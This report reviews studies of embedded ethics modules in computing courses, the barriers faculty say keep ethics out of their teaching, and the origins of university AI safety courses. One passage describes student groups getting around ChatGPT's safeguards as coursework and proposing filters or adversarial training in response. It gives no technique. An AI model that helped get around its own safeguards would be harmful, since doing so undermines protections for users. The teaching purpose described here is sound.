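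### A module on contact tracing

The University of Toronto runs one of the larger embedded programs. Courses with its modules had a total enrollment of more than 8,000 by 2024, according to the university's *U of T initiative encourages computer science students to incorporate ethics*. Professors of computer science and philosophy both take part, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative*. The university's *Contact Tracing* describes one module, a pair of one-hour sessions on contact tracing that Majedi, McClure and Wald developed for a first-year programming course.

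The module starts from a technical topic in the course, graphs, which are networks of points and links. If each person is a point and each meeting is a link, a program can follow the links from an infected person to everyone at risk.

In class, students receive a table from the University of Toronto's *Contact Tracing and Privacy Module 1*. Its eight rows show who was at which location and when, with no addresses or job titles. The students have to guess where someone called Mike lives and works, and what kind of gathering he attended on February 14. They can do this easily because Mike spends the evening at location A with several other people, the night at location B, and 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. at location C. Tiana leaves the gathering and reaches location B at exactly the same times as Mike, so students may also guess at their relationship, which neither agreed to reveal.

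In the next exercise, University of Toronto instructors give each group a fictional person and ask whether that person would care more about privacy or public health. One character, Mike, is an international student who walks dogs without a work permit. The job exposes Mike to COVID-19, but an app that shared data with the government could lead to deportation. Another character, Serge, has not told his family that he is gay and fears that the app will reveal visits to his boyfriend, whose chronic illness makes COVID-19 especially dangerous. Horton, who leads the program's assessment work, says that fictional people let students think through a problem without having to state their own opinion.

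For homework, students write a paragraph of 100 to 200 words about a new character, either a care-home resident or a hospital doctor. University of Toronto graders give it up to two points, with full marks for a proper paragraph that takes a definite position and supports it with details from the case.

In the second session, students learn that removing names from the data does not solve the privacy problem. Collecting less data works better, but it makes the app less useful to health officials. The homework, from the University of Toronto's *Contact Tracing and Privacy Module 2*, offers two designs. App A tracks users by GPS, keeps the data permanently and shares it with the police. App B uses Bluetooth to record only that two users have met, and deletes the record within two weeks. Students choose one and justify it to two characters who wanted different things, admitting what each will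 not get.

The module requires two hours of class and two short pieces of writing. Students see that a design decision about what to store has consequences for particular people. They also practice looking for effects the designer did not intend, which is useful in safety work, but they never test a system.

### Interest and confidence at Toronto

Horton, McIlraith and colleagues evaluated this module in *Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses* (2022). They compared students who took it in early 2021 with students in a different second-level programming course without an ethics module. At the start and end of the study, both groups answered six questions about their interest in ethical issues in technology and their confidence in dealing with them, with a maximum score of 42. The figures below come from Somerset's *Notes on 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses'*.

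| Group | Students | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the module | 217 | 28.1 | 32.4 |
| Did not | 624 | 27.9 | 28.2 |

The students who took the module gained about 3.9 points more than the others, or roughly 0.6 standard deviations, which is a large gain for two hours of class. The typical student who took it finished with a higher score than about 72% of the comparison group.

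The comparison group makes this study stronger than most, because an event in the news that term would have affected both groups. But nobody assigned the students at random. The comparison group had more women (38% against 24%) and more students whose parents had not been to college (15% against 6%). These differences probably don't explain the result, since the two groups started almost level. A bigger worry is that the score relies on students' reports about themselves. Students who have just spent two sessions with teachers who care about ethics may feel more confident without being more capable.

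The team describes two later studies in the University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations*. In one, from 2023, Horton and colleagues looked at students who had taken modules in several courses and concluded that "more is not necessarily better." A modest number of modules spread over the degree might be enough to sustain students' positive attitudes and confidence. If so, a department could get most of this benefit without putting a module in every course.

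*Do Embedded Ethics Modules Have Impact Beyond the Classroom?*, a 2024 study by Horton and colleagues, followed students into industrial and research jobs. It examined whether they went on to learn more about ethics on their own, whether they were better at recognizing ethical issues at work, and whether they thought the modules had helped. Horton and colleagues wrote that their results "suggest" such effects and that further assessment was needed. Horton was less guarded in the university's news article, which mentions "evidence that they are better able to identify ethical issues." The paper's wording seems safer, because part of the evidence is students' own opinion of whether the modules helped.

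The same article describes one student, Malaikah Hussain, who took the contact-tracing module in first year and later organized an event about electronic waste during an internship. This example is at least something a student did, not just an opinion, but the university picked it for a news story, and a student with that much interest might have organized the event anyway.

### Moral attitudes at Northeastern

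Northeastern University puts modules in courses closer to machine learning. Kopec, Magnani and colleagues studied its program in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2023). In fall 2021, Magnani and Ricks, who held joint posts in philosophy and computer science, ran modules in five courses: artificial intelligence, natural language processing, web development, cybersecurity and machine learning. The modules took up about one course's worth of their teaching.

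The machine learning module took two 100-minute sessions. Students discussed what makes a treatment or an outcome fair, then played an online game in which they tried to design a fair hiring procedure. They also considered why someone might reject a model that predicts perfectly. For homework, groups analyzed a hypothetical university admissions algorithm, listing the people it would affect and the values that might conflict. In the artificial intelligence course, the homework included imagining the worst that could happen if many people used an application such as a care robot.

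Kopec and colleagues asked students before and after the module to rate their agreement with several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They published their hypotheses and methods in advance, so they couldn't pick whichever results looked best. Of 416 students, 189 gave usable answers both times.

| Statement (shortened) | Before | After | Already gave the ideal answer |
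|---|---|---|---|
| Values enter technology design at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 | 25% |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 | 64% |
| Any design choice that the law permits is morally acceptable (the aim was disagreement) | 1.80 | 1.61 | 50% |
| Designers need to work with experts from a range of disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 | 61% |
| Before enrolling, I was sure I wanted to major in computing (a check) | 3.63 | 3.71 | |

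The last statement was a check for noise, because it is about the students' past, which the module could not change. Agreement with it still rose by 0.08, as did agreement that designers should consider the moral implications of their choices. Agreement with the statement about other disciplines rose by 0.07. Only the statements about values in design and about the law had a significantly larger change in agreement than the check. Most students already held the attitudes that the module was meant to encourage, which left little room for improvement.

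Students were more positive when asked directly about the module. They agreed that it had made them better at noticing ethical implications (4.13), had motivated them to address ethical concerns in their careers (4.03) and would help them find assistance with such concerns (3.88). They disagreed that it had improved their programming (2.58), so they were not just agreeing with everything, but they could have overrated the benefits that their teachers obviously hoped for. With no comparison group, the safest conclusion is that the modules changed one or two attitudes slightly and left students feeling better prepared.

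Kopec and colleagues conclude that an ordinary university could probably run a program like theirs, which had no philosophy PhD students and, in some courses, little help from the computer science instructors. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the size of the effects described above.

### Assignments across three years at Virginia Tech

Farghally, Seyam and Ellis (*Embedded Ethics in CS*, 2025) added ethics assignments to a second-year, a third-year and a fourth-year course at Virginia Tech in spring 2024, without needing a visiting philosopher.

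- **Second year:** In a programming course, students wrote three online posts of 150 to 300 words, which counted for 1.5% of the grade. One was about who owns music made with generative AI, and accompanied a project on playlists.
- **Third year:** In an algorithms course, students wrote four reports worth 5% of the grade. For one of them they learned to calculate an algorithm's carbon footprint. Another was about discrimination in the queue for organ transplants, and went with a lesson on priority queues, which decide what a program handles first.
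- **Fourth year:** Teams building software with language models had to list at least three ethical implications of their project early in the term. At the end, they reported how they had dealt with them.

Farghally and colleagues asked students the same six questions before and after the ethics modules, and matched the answers of 444 students in a second-year course, 121 in a third-year course and 38 in a fourth-year course. Ratings rose significantly on four of the six questions in both the second-year and third-year courses, mostly on confidence in reasoning about ethical issues and defending a position. In the fourth-year course, ratings rose significantly on only one question.

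The weak result among fourth-year students has several possible explanations. A class of 38 is too small to reveal modest gains. These students had already taken a compulsory ethics course, so they may have had less to learn, and their project involved no ethics essays. Farghally and colleagues think the earlier course may have made a difference, but the surveys cannot separate these explanations. None of the three classes had a comparison group.

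The fourth-year projects could have provided better evidence than the surveys. Each team identified its project's ethical problems in week 3 and described in week 14 how it had addressed them, so a researcher could have compared the two documents and checked the finished software. The published evaluation instead relies on the students' ratings.

About half of the second- and third-year students wanted similar assignments in other courses, which is decent but not enthusiastic support for extra writing in a programming course.

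### Reasoning and memory

Researchers have long relied on self-assessment to evaluate ethics teaching. In *Teaching Ethics in Computing*, Brown, Xie and colleagues (2024) reviewed 100 papers and shorter contributions on teaching computing ethics, published up to 2022 in ACM's computing education conferences and journal. Only 59% mentioned assessing or grading students. Although 69% included some evaluation of the teaching, most of these used student surveys, course evaluations or the instructors' own reflections. Most papers did not explain what they meant by ethics, which makes it hard to test whether students have learned it. Many identified measuring students' knowledge as a particular challenge.

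Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari (2025), in *Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula*, came closer to measuring a skill. They studied a graduate machine learning course at the University of Colorado Boulder in spring 2024 that included ethics in its homework all term. Students applied methods for explaining a model's output, checked a speech-based depression detection system for privacy leaks and demographic bias, and tested ways to reduce the bias.

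At the start and end of the course, students rated 28 statements about AI ethics and wrote about three imaginary systems. One estimated lung damage from X-rays, another detected poor mental health from phone recordings, and the third sorted job applicants. Jayapal and colleagues graded how deeply each essay dealt with each ethical theme, from 0 (not mentioned) to 3 (an analysis of tensions and trade-offs).

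The ratings did not change significantly, but the essays improved a little. Average depth rose from 1.40 to 1.60, equivalent to one theme in five moving up a level. Students did not raise noticeably more themes than before. The 33 students who answered both times gained about 0.29 on average.

This result is more interesting than a rise in confidence, but it is fragile. The questions were the same both times, so students may have benefited from having seen them before. The study had no comparison group, and Jayapal and colleagues could not tell whether students had used generative AI to write their answers. The three graders, who had designed the scale, agreed on the depth of students' discussion of fairness only about half the time, so the researchers dropped that theme from the analysis. A department that has to assess ethics for ABET will probably have similar trouble.

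Students may soon forget the details of what they learn. In early 2021, 175 first-year students at Technological University Dublin worked through four case studies on the ethics of programming. *Measuring the Longitudinal Impact of Teaching Programming Ethics to First Year Students* (2022) describes what they remembered six months later. Some could recall the cases and the issues in detail, while others barely remembered the cases but did remember general ethical themes. The paper presents this as support for spreading ethics throughout the degree. That fits Horton and colleagues' suggestion of occasional modules, though they measured attitudes, not memory. Remembering the theme may be enough for a programmer who only needs to notice a problem and ask for help, but not for someone who has to carry out a test.

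### From attitudes to conduct

A more ethical attitude is valuable mainly if it changes what people do. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers randomly assigned 78 participants to read that the company's culture rested on the ACM's code of ethics, along with a short version of the code. The other 90 read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

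Everyone then read 11 scenarios, many of them based on dilemmas that programmers had described online, and picked one of two actions or said they were unsure. The code made no significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. The result was the same after the researchers excluded students who had neither opened the full code nor spent 30 seconds on the page that linked to it.

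Reading a code is a much weaker treatment than arguing about a case for two hours, so the experiment doesn't show that modules fail. With 168 people, it could also have missed small effects, and both groups had been told that the company was ethical. In other fields, several studies have found that people make fewer unethical decisions when they see a code, while others have found no effect. The experiment bears more directly on ABET's proposal to define professional responsibilities by established codes of ethics, because students who can say what a code requires may not decide any differently.

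The answers to a scenario modeled on Volkswagen's emissions scandal are more worrying for anyone who relies on attitude surveys. Volkswagen's software cut some cars' pollution to legal levels only when it detected an inspection. In the experiment, 12 of the 63 students and 42 of the 105 professionals were willing to write test-evading software. Yet 100 of the professionals said that ethical behavior is definitely or probably important for success in an organization, so at least 37 of them held that view and were still willing to write the software. Howland and colleagues described a similar mismatch between engineering students' moral reasoning and their cheating.

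These were also only stated choices, made without pressure from a manager or deadline. People may behave worse in a real job, or better if colleagues object.

The experiment had one encouraging result. All 19 students who recognized the Volkswagen story declined to write the software, while 12 of the other 44 were willing to write it. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may decide better if they can connect their choices with well-known cases. This needs a proper test, since students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways, but it gives instructors a reason to use real cases. The Northeastern module used one, Amazon's hiring algorithm, which was biased against women.

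### Individual conscience or institutions

In *You Can't Sit With Us*, Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei (2021) reviewed computing education research and syllabi for AI ethics courses. They argued that computer science departments reduce ethics to whatever fits their own methods and do not engage seriously with the humanities and social sciences, whose knowledge they tend to rank below technical knowledge. In their view, this produces a myth of the technologist as an "ethical unicorn" who can do everything alone. If they are right, a module that trains each student's conscience may be training the wrong thing, because addressing many harms requires regulators, company procedures or experts from other fields.

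The Volkswagen case supports critics who say that teaching individuals to notice ethical problems is not enough. Some of the company's software engineers did object to management, but they didn't take their concerns to the authorities, probably because they lacked a safe and effective way to stop the problem. The Toronto homework is open to the same criticism because one student decides which app a whole population should use, when in reality a health ministry and a privacy regulator would have a say. At Northeastern, the attitude most relevant to this objection, the belief that designers need experts from other disciplines, hardly changed.

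Embedded programs have a partial answer because they already bring in another discipline. Philosophers help write and teach the modules at both universities. Coyne, a philosopher at Toronto, says that colleagues in computer science point out ethical problems in their material, and philosophers contribute the ideas that clarify them. But law and sociology are just as relevant as philosophy to a contact-tracing app, and students may see the philosopher for only a few hours a term. At Northeastern, Kopec and colleagues wanted to work more closely with the computer science instructors but mostly failed to do so.

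Another answer is that individual conscience and institutions both matter. Kopec and colleagues acknowledge social and economic obstacles that a short module cannot remove, and treat awareness among designers as a first step. Kumar makes a similar argument for spreading ethics across the curriculum. Brown and colleagues describe how engineering education distinguishes micro-ethics (individual decisions) from macro-ethics (a profession's effects on society and politics). Many researchers in that field want students to learn both.

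Instructors can also teach about institutions directly. Weichert, who led the audit of 250 computer science degrees, developed a unit that does this with Dunlap and other colleagues. *The AI Policy Module* (2025) describes the unit's three 75-minute lectures in a graduate computing ethics course. Students compared AI policy in the United States, China and the European Union, and discussed the limits companies place on their chatbots. An earlier version was part of a machine learning course, so the material can work as an embedded module.

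The researchers surveyed 44 students before the lectures and 30 afterwards, and found significant changes on 6 of 14 statements. On a five-point scale, support for more protection of society from AI rose from 3.95 to 4.33, and intention to follow news about regulation rose from 3.11 to 3.67. Yet students also became slightly more inclined to think that the government already regulates AI adequately (from 2.41 to 2.67). Their confidence in applying ethical principles or policies to their own AI work did not change significantly.

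These results are less certain than they look, because the researchers compared the later answers with the earlier average as if that average were exact, which exaggerates statistical significance. A third fewer students also answered the second time. The lectures probably made students more interested in how governments and companies control AI. Nobody knows whether those students will be better at persuading an employer to change its plans.

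Raji and colleagues seem right that modules cannot replace institutions, and their objection is a good reason for students to also discuss reporting channels, regulators and other professions. It is a weaker reason to drop the modules, because a company's safety procedures still depend on employees noticing when something is wrong.

### Safety skills

None of these researchers measured whether students became safety-literate. Some of the teaching came fairly close, though.

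The University of Toronto's *Embedded Ethics Module* describes a module on vaccine distribution in which students start with an algorithm that delivers as many doses as possible, then look for ethical problems with that goal. The exercise is related to reward misspecification. The university's *Modules* also includes a two-hour class for machine learning students on the objectives of recommender systems. An instructor could turn either into a safety lesson by asking students to design a test that reveals the problem with the objective.

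The Colorado essays tested something like the ability to recognize failures. The imaginary X-ray system had been trained on data from patients at a single private hospital, and radiologists elsewhere were going to use it. A good answer would point out that the system might fail on different patients. But the researchers had put concerns about unrepresentative training data under fairness, the theme they dropped because the graders disagreed. The remaining scores reflect how fully a student discussed a concern, not whether the student could check it.

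The most practical exercise was the homework for the AI Policy Module. It asked groups of two or three either to get around an AI model's safeguards or to make a model follow an ethical principle better, and then to propose a policy to prevent the harm they had found. All 18 groups chose to get around the safeguards, and most used ChatGPT. Some failed and were surprised at how hard it was, while others were surprised that they succeeded. Many groups proposed little more than that the model should not behave that way. Others proposed technical measures, such as a filter on the model's answers or extra training on attacks.

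This one assignment involved all three parts of safety literacy and suggests that students find it easier to expose a failure than to fix it. But the instructors graded it on completion, so there is no measure of how well students did. Weichert and colleagues note that instructors could grade the depth of the work instead, and they plan to specify more clearly which technical remedies they want.

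The professor with a two-week safety unit could run a better study than any of these. In a required course with several sections, the instructors could randomly assign some sections to take the unit early in the term and the others late. After the early sections finished the unit and before the late ones started it, every student would get a model with known faults and an hour to write a plan for testing it. Graders who did not know which section a student came from would count the faults each plan could reveal. Every student would still get the unit, and the graded plans would give the department direct evidence for its next ABET review.

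## What instructors and departments say stops them

A department could run that trial only if its instructors agreed to give up two weeks of the course. Since 2020, researchers have surveyed computing academics several times about why many of them leave ethics out. Nobody appears to have asked machine learning instructors the same question about AI safety, so the ethics surveys are the best available guide to how a safety unit would fare.

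An earlier study, *More Than "If Time Allows"* (Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, 2020), looked at 20 technical AI and machine learning courses that mentioned ethics in a syllabus or catalog description. Most left the subject to the last two classes of the term. One instructor didn't schedule it and listed it as a discussion topic "if time allows." That was one course, and all 20 came from 12 well-known US universities, so the phrase can't be taken as typical, but instructors in later surveys also complained about time.

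### Full courses and fixed syllabi

Smith, Payne and colleagues (2023) surveyed 138 instructors for *Incorporating Ethics in Computing Courses*, more than 90% of them in the United States. Each picked a course they taught often or thought typical of their teaching. The researchers classified 118 of these courses, of which 76 (64%) included some ethics.

Few respondents were hostile to teaching ethics. About 93% thought students gain from discussing it, and 76% said it does not hinder students from learning core computing topics. Weichert and colleagues made opinion look more divided when they cited the survey as showing that 40% of respondents thought ethics draws attention away from core material. That figure applies only to the instructors who left ethics out, or about 17 people.

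Those instructors also said that they had too much technical material to cover, that ethics belonged in another course or department, or that it had nothing to do with their subject. One algorithms instructor cared about ethics but couldn't think of an issue that fit the class, and added that in machine learning the connection to ethics would be obvious. Another couldn't change the course because they weren't on the curriculum committee.

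Only 40% of the 42 said they faced specific barriers. Smith and colleagues also asked the other 60% for their reasons and pooled all the answers, so some of the six "barriers" they list are preferences.

In *Towards a More Inclusive Curriculum*, Barkhuff, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 318 US computing educators. They asked the 56 who had never taught any ethics why they hadn't, and 46 apparently answered. They also asked all respondents why their own colleagues don't teach it.

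| Reason for not teaching ethics | Given by people who have never taught it, about themselves | Given by people who teach it, about their colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Little flexibility in course content | 57% | 48% |
| Other courses should cover it | 46% | 44% |
| Unfamiliar with ethics | 33% | 51% |
| Takes a lot of time | 24% | 39% |
| Department offers too little reward | 20% | Not in the top five |
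| Less important than technical content | Not in the top five | 47% |

People who leave ethics out mostly blame the course, while people who teach it more often blame their colleagues' knowledge or priorities. Both groups have a motive for their explanations, since saying that a syllabus is full is more comfortable than admitting a lack of interest in the subject, and people who have made room for ethics may underrate the constraints on those who haven't.

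"Little flexibility" is also ambiguous. An instructor who wasn't on the curriculum committee would mean that somebody else controls the syllabus, in which case more individual freedom might get ethics taught. But if the instructor designed the course and filled it with algorithms, the phrase means that ethics ranked below everything else, and more freedom would change nothing.

### Shortages of staff

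European departments complained more about staff. In January 2020, Stavrakakis, Gordon and colleagues sent a questionnaire to two academic networks that reached 152 universities, and reported the results in *The teaching of computer ethics on computer science and related degree programmes* (2021). They got one reply from each of 61 universities in 23 countries, a response rate of 40%. At 22 of these universities, computing students learned no computer ethics. Of those 22 respondents, 16 (73%) blamed a lack of time, 16 a lack of staff and 11 (50%) a lack of expertise. Three said ethics isn't that important, and nine said their university planned to start teaching it.

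About half of the 39 universities that did teach ethics spent no more than five hours a semester on it, and only six respondents felt sure that their institution taught enough.

Computing students learned ethics at 18 of the 19 technical universities in the sample but at only 21 of the 42 general ones. General universities are more likely to have a philosophy department, so having ethicists on campus evidently doesn't get ethics into a computing degree. Computing departments at general universities may assume that students will learn ethics elsewhere, while computing students at technical universities may share an ethics requirement with engineering students.

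Researchers disagree about whether instructors lack the skill to teach ethics. In Smith and colleagues' survey, 67% felt confident that they could include ethics in a computing class, and 15% did not. Feeling confident doesn't show that they could teach it well, and one respondent worried that colleagues would teach the subject badly because it had never been part of their training or reading. In *Evaluating UK academics' perspectives of ethics education within computer science degree programmes*, O'Shea (2024) found that about 92% of the 32 respondents had received no training in teaching computer ethics. About eight of them explained why their university taught no ethics, but O'Shea's table and text contradict each other on whether those eight blamed a lack of expertise, so that result is unusable.

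In *Where are the Faculty?*, Carraro, Marchese and Angeli (2026) of the University of Trento argue that computing educators have neglected this problem. They informally reviewed conference programs and journals since 2020 and found that most papers were about students and few dealt with faculty perspectives. In their view, CS2023 and similar guidelines assume that technically trained professors can teach social and ethical material. The paper is a position paper with no survey data, so it is better evidence of a gap in the research than of how many professors are unprepared.

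According to Georgia Tech's *Surveys Show High Demand for Ethics in Computer Science Programs* (2024), Barkhuff also surveyed the associate chairs and deans responsible for graduate studies at 81 US computing programs. Of these, 72% thought master's programs should require ethics, but only 46% said their institution required an ethics course. At least a quarter of the programs therefore had no ethics requirement even though a senior official favored one.

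One barrier was that a new course would push out a technical one. Some faculty also believed that students had covered ethics as undergraduates, though departments didn't always know what their incoming students had studied.

### How far to trust the answers

Smith and colleagues mentioned ethics in their recruitment messages, as did Barkhuff and colleagues, so people who dislike the idea of teaching it probably ignored the invitations. In the survey by Barkhuff and colleagues, 82% of respondents had taught some ethics, and only six thought nobody needed to teach it. Weichert and colleagues warn that voluntary surveys probably overstate how common ethics teaching is. Barkhuff and Zegura's random sample avoids that problem, but it covers programs rather than instructors.

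The numbers are also small, with fewer than 120 people across the four surveys explaining why they or their university taught no ethics. *Barriers that Programming Instructors Face While Performing Emergency Pedagogical Design* (2025), a study of how instructors respond to students' use of AI tools, surveyed 169 computing faculty through mailing lists of unknown size. It presents the results as a description of the people who replied, not as an estimate for faculty in general. The ethics surveys deserve the same caution.

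Instructors' reports are still useful for things that outsiders can't observe, such as whether an instructor had any say in a syllabus that omits ethics. Instructors can also say what would help. Among those in Barkhuff and colleagues' survey who taught ethics, 87% wanted case studies or other class activities, and only 3% said they had all the resources they needed.

The reasons instructors give for not teaching ethics are weak evidence of what would happen if someone removed the obstacle. An instructor who gained a free week might spend it on another algorithm. Smith and colleagues found that instructors were more likely to teach ethics if they had a professional community to discuss it with, and they recommended building such communities. But teaching ethics also gives instructors a reason to look for others who do, so the correlation doesn't show that building communities would lead more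 instructors to teach it. Carraro and colleagues sensibly propose checking surveys and interviews against the same professors' syllabi and grading guides.

### What a requirement could change

An accreditor or a faculty senate could remove some of these obstacles, but not others, by requiring ethics or safety content.

| Obstacle | Likely effect of a requirement |
|---|---|
| Ethics has low priority | Removes most of it, because the program must show that it covers the subject |
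| The course or degree is full | Makes room, at the expense of another topic |
| The instructor can't change the syllabus | Removes it, because whoever controls the syllabus must act |
| Nobody has time to teach it | Leaves it in place unless the university pays for staff |
| Nobody knows how to teach it | Leaves it in place, though it may prompt training or hiring |
| A professor objects on principle | Overrides the objection without answering it |

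A comment in O'Shea's survey supports the first row. One academic wrote that the degree's project module included ethics because the BCS, the professional body that accredits computing degrees in the UK, required it. The academic added that there were no plans for a separate ethics module.

Requiring an ethics course doesn't provide the staff to teach it. One of Smith and colleagues' respondents had to create an ethics course from scratch after the administration demanded one to make the degree look closer to the board's idea of the university's mission. The administration provided "merely a course number and title." Georgia Tech requires undergraduates in computing to take an ethics course, which the college once taught in several small sections to encourage discussion. As enrollment grew, the course became a large lecture with smaller sessions run by teaching assistants. Every student still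 meets the requirement, but probably has less chance to argue with a professor.

An accreditation requirement could help with staffing, because a chair could cite an approaching review when asking a dean for a new post. That works only if the university has money and can find somebody to hire. Otherwise, the department will probably do the minimum that satisfies the visiting reviewers.

### Objections of principle

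Some professors would object to teaching ethics even if they had enough time and training. Barkhuff told Georgia Tech that some educators resist it because they think it brings politics into the classroom, though the university published no figure for how many. The objection has some merit because deciding whether a hiring model is fair can involve taking a side on affirmative action. A professor could argue that academic freedom includes not having to promote a contested view.

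Carraro and colleagues anticipate the question "Should I even be aiming to transmit values?" and reply that instructors already do. An assignment that rewards only speed, for example, implies that discrimination is a secondary concern. Leaving ethics out is not neutral, as they argue, but this doesn't settle whose values a department may require its members to teach. A department can avoid most of the conflict by requiring students to analyze a dispute and letting them reach their own conclusions, as the Toronto module on contact tracing does.

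The political objection is weaker against safety content. Students can test whether a medical model fails on patients from another hospital without committing to a party or an ideology. The objection would be stronger against a class on whether governments should slow AI development, so the professor with the two-week unit would do well to limit the unit to finding and fixing failures.

Other professors say that ethics is another department's job. One of Smith and colleagues' respondents, who taught algorithms, wanted to defer to philosophers because of their expertise in moral philosophy. This is partly a claim of academic freedom, since it concerns who decides the scope of a course, and partly an admission that they lack the expertise to teach ethics. Smith and colleagues answer that a machine learning instructor can learn enough about the ethics of machine learning to teach it without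 reading Kant.

Few computing academics want to hand ethics teaching over completely to other departments. In Smith and colleagues' survey, 71.5% rejected the idea that departments such as philosophy should teach ethics topics instead of computing faculty. Barkhuff and colleagues found that only 4.5% wanted ethics taught solely by outsiders, while 72% preferred a team from several disciplines. The argument that another department should teach the material hardly applies to safety, because a philosophy department is unlikely to teach students how to test a model. A professor could still say that safety belongs in a colleague's computing course.

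Academic freedom is not among the six reasons that Smith and colleagues identified or the five that Stavrakakis and colleagues offered their respondents. Instructors complained more about having too little control over a course than about anyone forcing material into it. That may be because few of them faced a strict requirement, and because the people most likely to refuse one were probably the least likely to answer a survey about ethics.

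### AI safety and what students want

A shortage of faculty looks like a bigger obstacle to teaching safety than to teaching ethics. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (Cowit, Tadimalla and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 survey by the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments and laboratories. The association contacted 149 academic units that typically awarded more than 200 undergraduate computing degrees a year. Of the 56 that replied, 95% named a lack of faculty as the top obstacle to teaching more AI. Departments that can't staff ordinary AI courses will struggle to find someone who can teach students to probe a model for dangerous behavior.

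The same survey found that 60% of these units required no AI course for their general computing degree. If ABET added safety to the rules for all computing degrees, many departments would have to add a required AI course or fit the topic into another course, such as software engineering.

Cowit and colleagues also held 32 discussions with 202 people involved in AI education. Participants called for continuing faculty training in AI and its ethics, especially at poorer institutions. Training might be the quickest remedy, but participants also said faculty had little time to learn new subjects.

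Recent faculty surveys about AI mostly concern its use as a classroom tool. *Perceptions and Utilization of GenAI Tools among Data Science Students and Faculty* (2026) seems to cover only 13 faculty members, judging by the percentages. Of these, 46% called ethical concerns such as bias a challenge in bringing AI tools into their courses. Their answers are about teaching with chatbots and don't show whether they would teach students how chatbots fail.

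The closest thing to a student survey on safety is *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, for which Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) surveyed 139 students and recent graduates, most of them in computing or data science programs at one private US university. The respondents rated their concern about 12 named risks, including bias, security flaws and misuse. They then read about ten applications, such as a job-matching platform and drones that respond automatically to threats, and answered questions about how risky each seemed and how willing they were to adopt it. These questions didn't name any specific risks.

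Respondents worried more about the named risks than about the applications. Those in AI-related fields were more concerned about the named risks than the comparison group was, but they saw less risk in the applications and were more willing to adopt them. If that pattern is real, a lecture that lists AI risks may not teach students to spot one in a product, which is a reason to have them test systems. But the comparison group had only 23 people, and students who rated the risk of a smart-home assistant low may have had good reason if they understood how it works. Yu and colleagues also asked what students expected from education about AI risks, but will report those answers in another paper.

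In *Towards an AI Buddy for every University Student?* (2026), a survey of university students in many subjects, 38.8% wanted more AI-related courses. Common themes in their requests included AI's ethical and social implications and data security. A similar share, 38.9%, didn't know of any AI-related courses at their university. A safety elective might therefore attract more students if departments advertised it better, but these figures don't suggest that most machine learning students would choose it.

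## How AI safety courses entered universities

Students at some universities can take a course on AI safety, usually because a professor, a postdoctoral fellow or a student group started one. As far as the public record shows, no degree requires any of these courses. The people who started them chose most of the content, and several had help from an outside donor.

### From a student seminar to a Stanford course

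In 2018, Stanford fellow Paul Edwards and epidemiologist Steve Luby began developing a first-year class on preventing human extinction. Edwards had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change. The class covered pandemics, climate change, nuclear winter and advanced AI. Edwards expected students to worry about AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, but some were more worried that AI would become as smart as humans and destroy them, according to *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a Washington Post article reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News.

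Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker started by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave Edwards and Luby more than $1.5 million to launch the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). SERI supports student research on AI safety and sponsors a student group, Stanford AI Alignment. In fall 2022 the group advertised a student-led seminar for course credit, and by the following summer 100 students had completed its discussions. Edwards told the newspaper that a new postdoctoral fellow would soon teach alignment in the computer science department as "a regular Stanford class."

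The regular class is apparently Introduction to AI Safety (CS120). According to Stanford's page *Max Lamparth*, Lamparth created the course and held a fellowship at three Stanford centers, including SERI. Lamparth's advisers were Edwards, Luby and Clark Barrett, the professor to whom the course site refers students with concerns. Open Philanthropy's money therefore probably helped the course indirectly, by supporting SERI, where Lamparth worked.

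Students need no background in machine learning, and SERI's *Courses* also lists the class under science, technology and society. The class covers how engineers encode human preferences in a model, how attackers break models, how researchers look inside them, and how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves. Students take weekly quizzes on the readings and complete a final project worth a third of the grade. According to Stanford (2025), the project can be an experiment, a literature review or a set of policy recommendations, so a student could pass without testing a model.

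Lamparth could revise the class quickly. The fall 2025 schedule has a session on AI and mental health, taught by two people from OpenAI, that was not on the 2024 schedule (Stanford, 2024). The course's future is less clear, because Lamparth's fellowship has ended and the latest schedule on the course site is for fall 2025.

### Berkeley and Princeton

At the University of California, Berkeley, undergraduates teach the introductory AI safety course through DeCal, the university's program of student-run classes. DeCal classes normally need a faculty sponsor and approval from the department and the Academic Senate. Tan and colleagues describe the course as an accessible introduction with readings, written reflections and two or three small coding projects. The Berkeley AI Safety Student Initiative, which runs the course, also has a research program. According to Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation,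 Open Philanthropy recommended a $227,000 grant to the university to support the group, but it is not clear how much went to the course.

Berkeley faculty have found another way to give credit for safety work, through an existing statistics course. In *AI Interpretability*, Fithian, Holliday and Richardson invite students to a Friday reading group on how far people can trust explanations of a model's inner workings. A limited number can earn two units if they attend, take part and complete a group project.

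Princeton's courses are graduate seminars. Tan and colleagues describe one from 2024, COS 597Q, in which students read technical papers and replicated or extended them in coding projects. Their comparison table rates the seminar's technical practice as "limited," however, so it is unclear how much coding students did. In spring 2025 Princeton offered another seminar, taught by Peter Henderson, in which debates about research papers counted for 35% of the grade. In each debate, according to Princeton's *COS 598A*, one student presents a paper for no more than eight minutes, two criticize it and two defend it. Every student must sign up for two debates.

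### Harvard's course

Harvard's first AI safety course is the best documented of the group. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works part time at OpenAI, announced it in *Call for suggestions*, an online post asking readers what the graduate course, planned for that fall, should cover. The topics Barak hoped to include were misuse, surveillance, bias and loss of control, along with lessons from aviation, drug safety and nuclear arms control.

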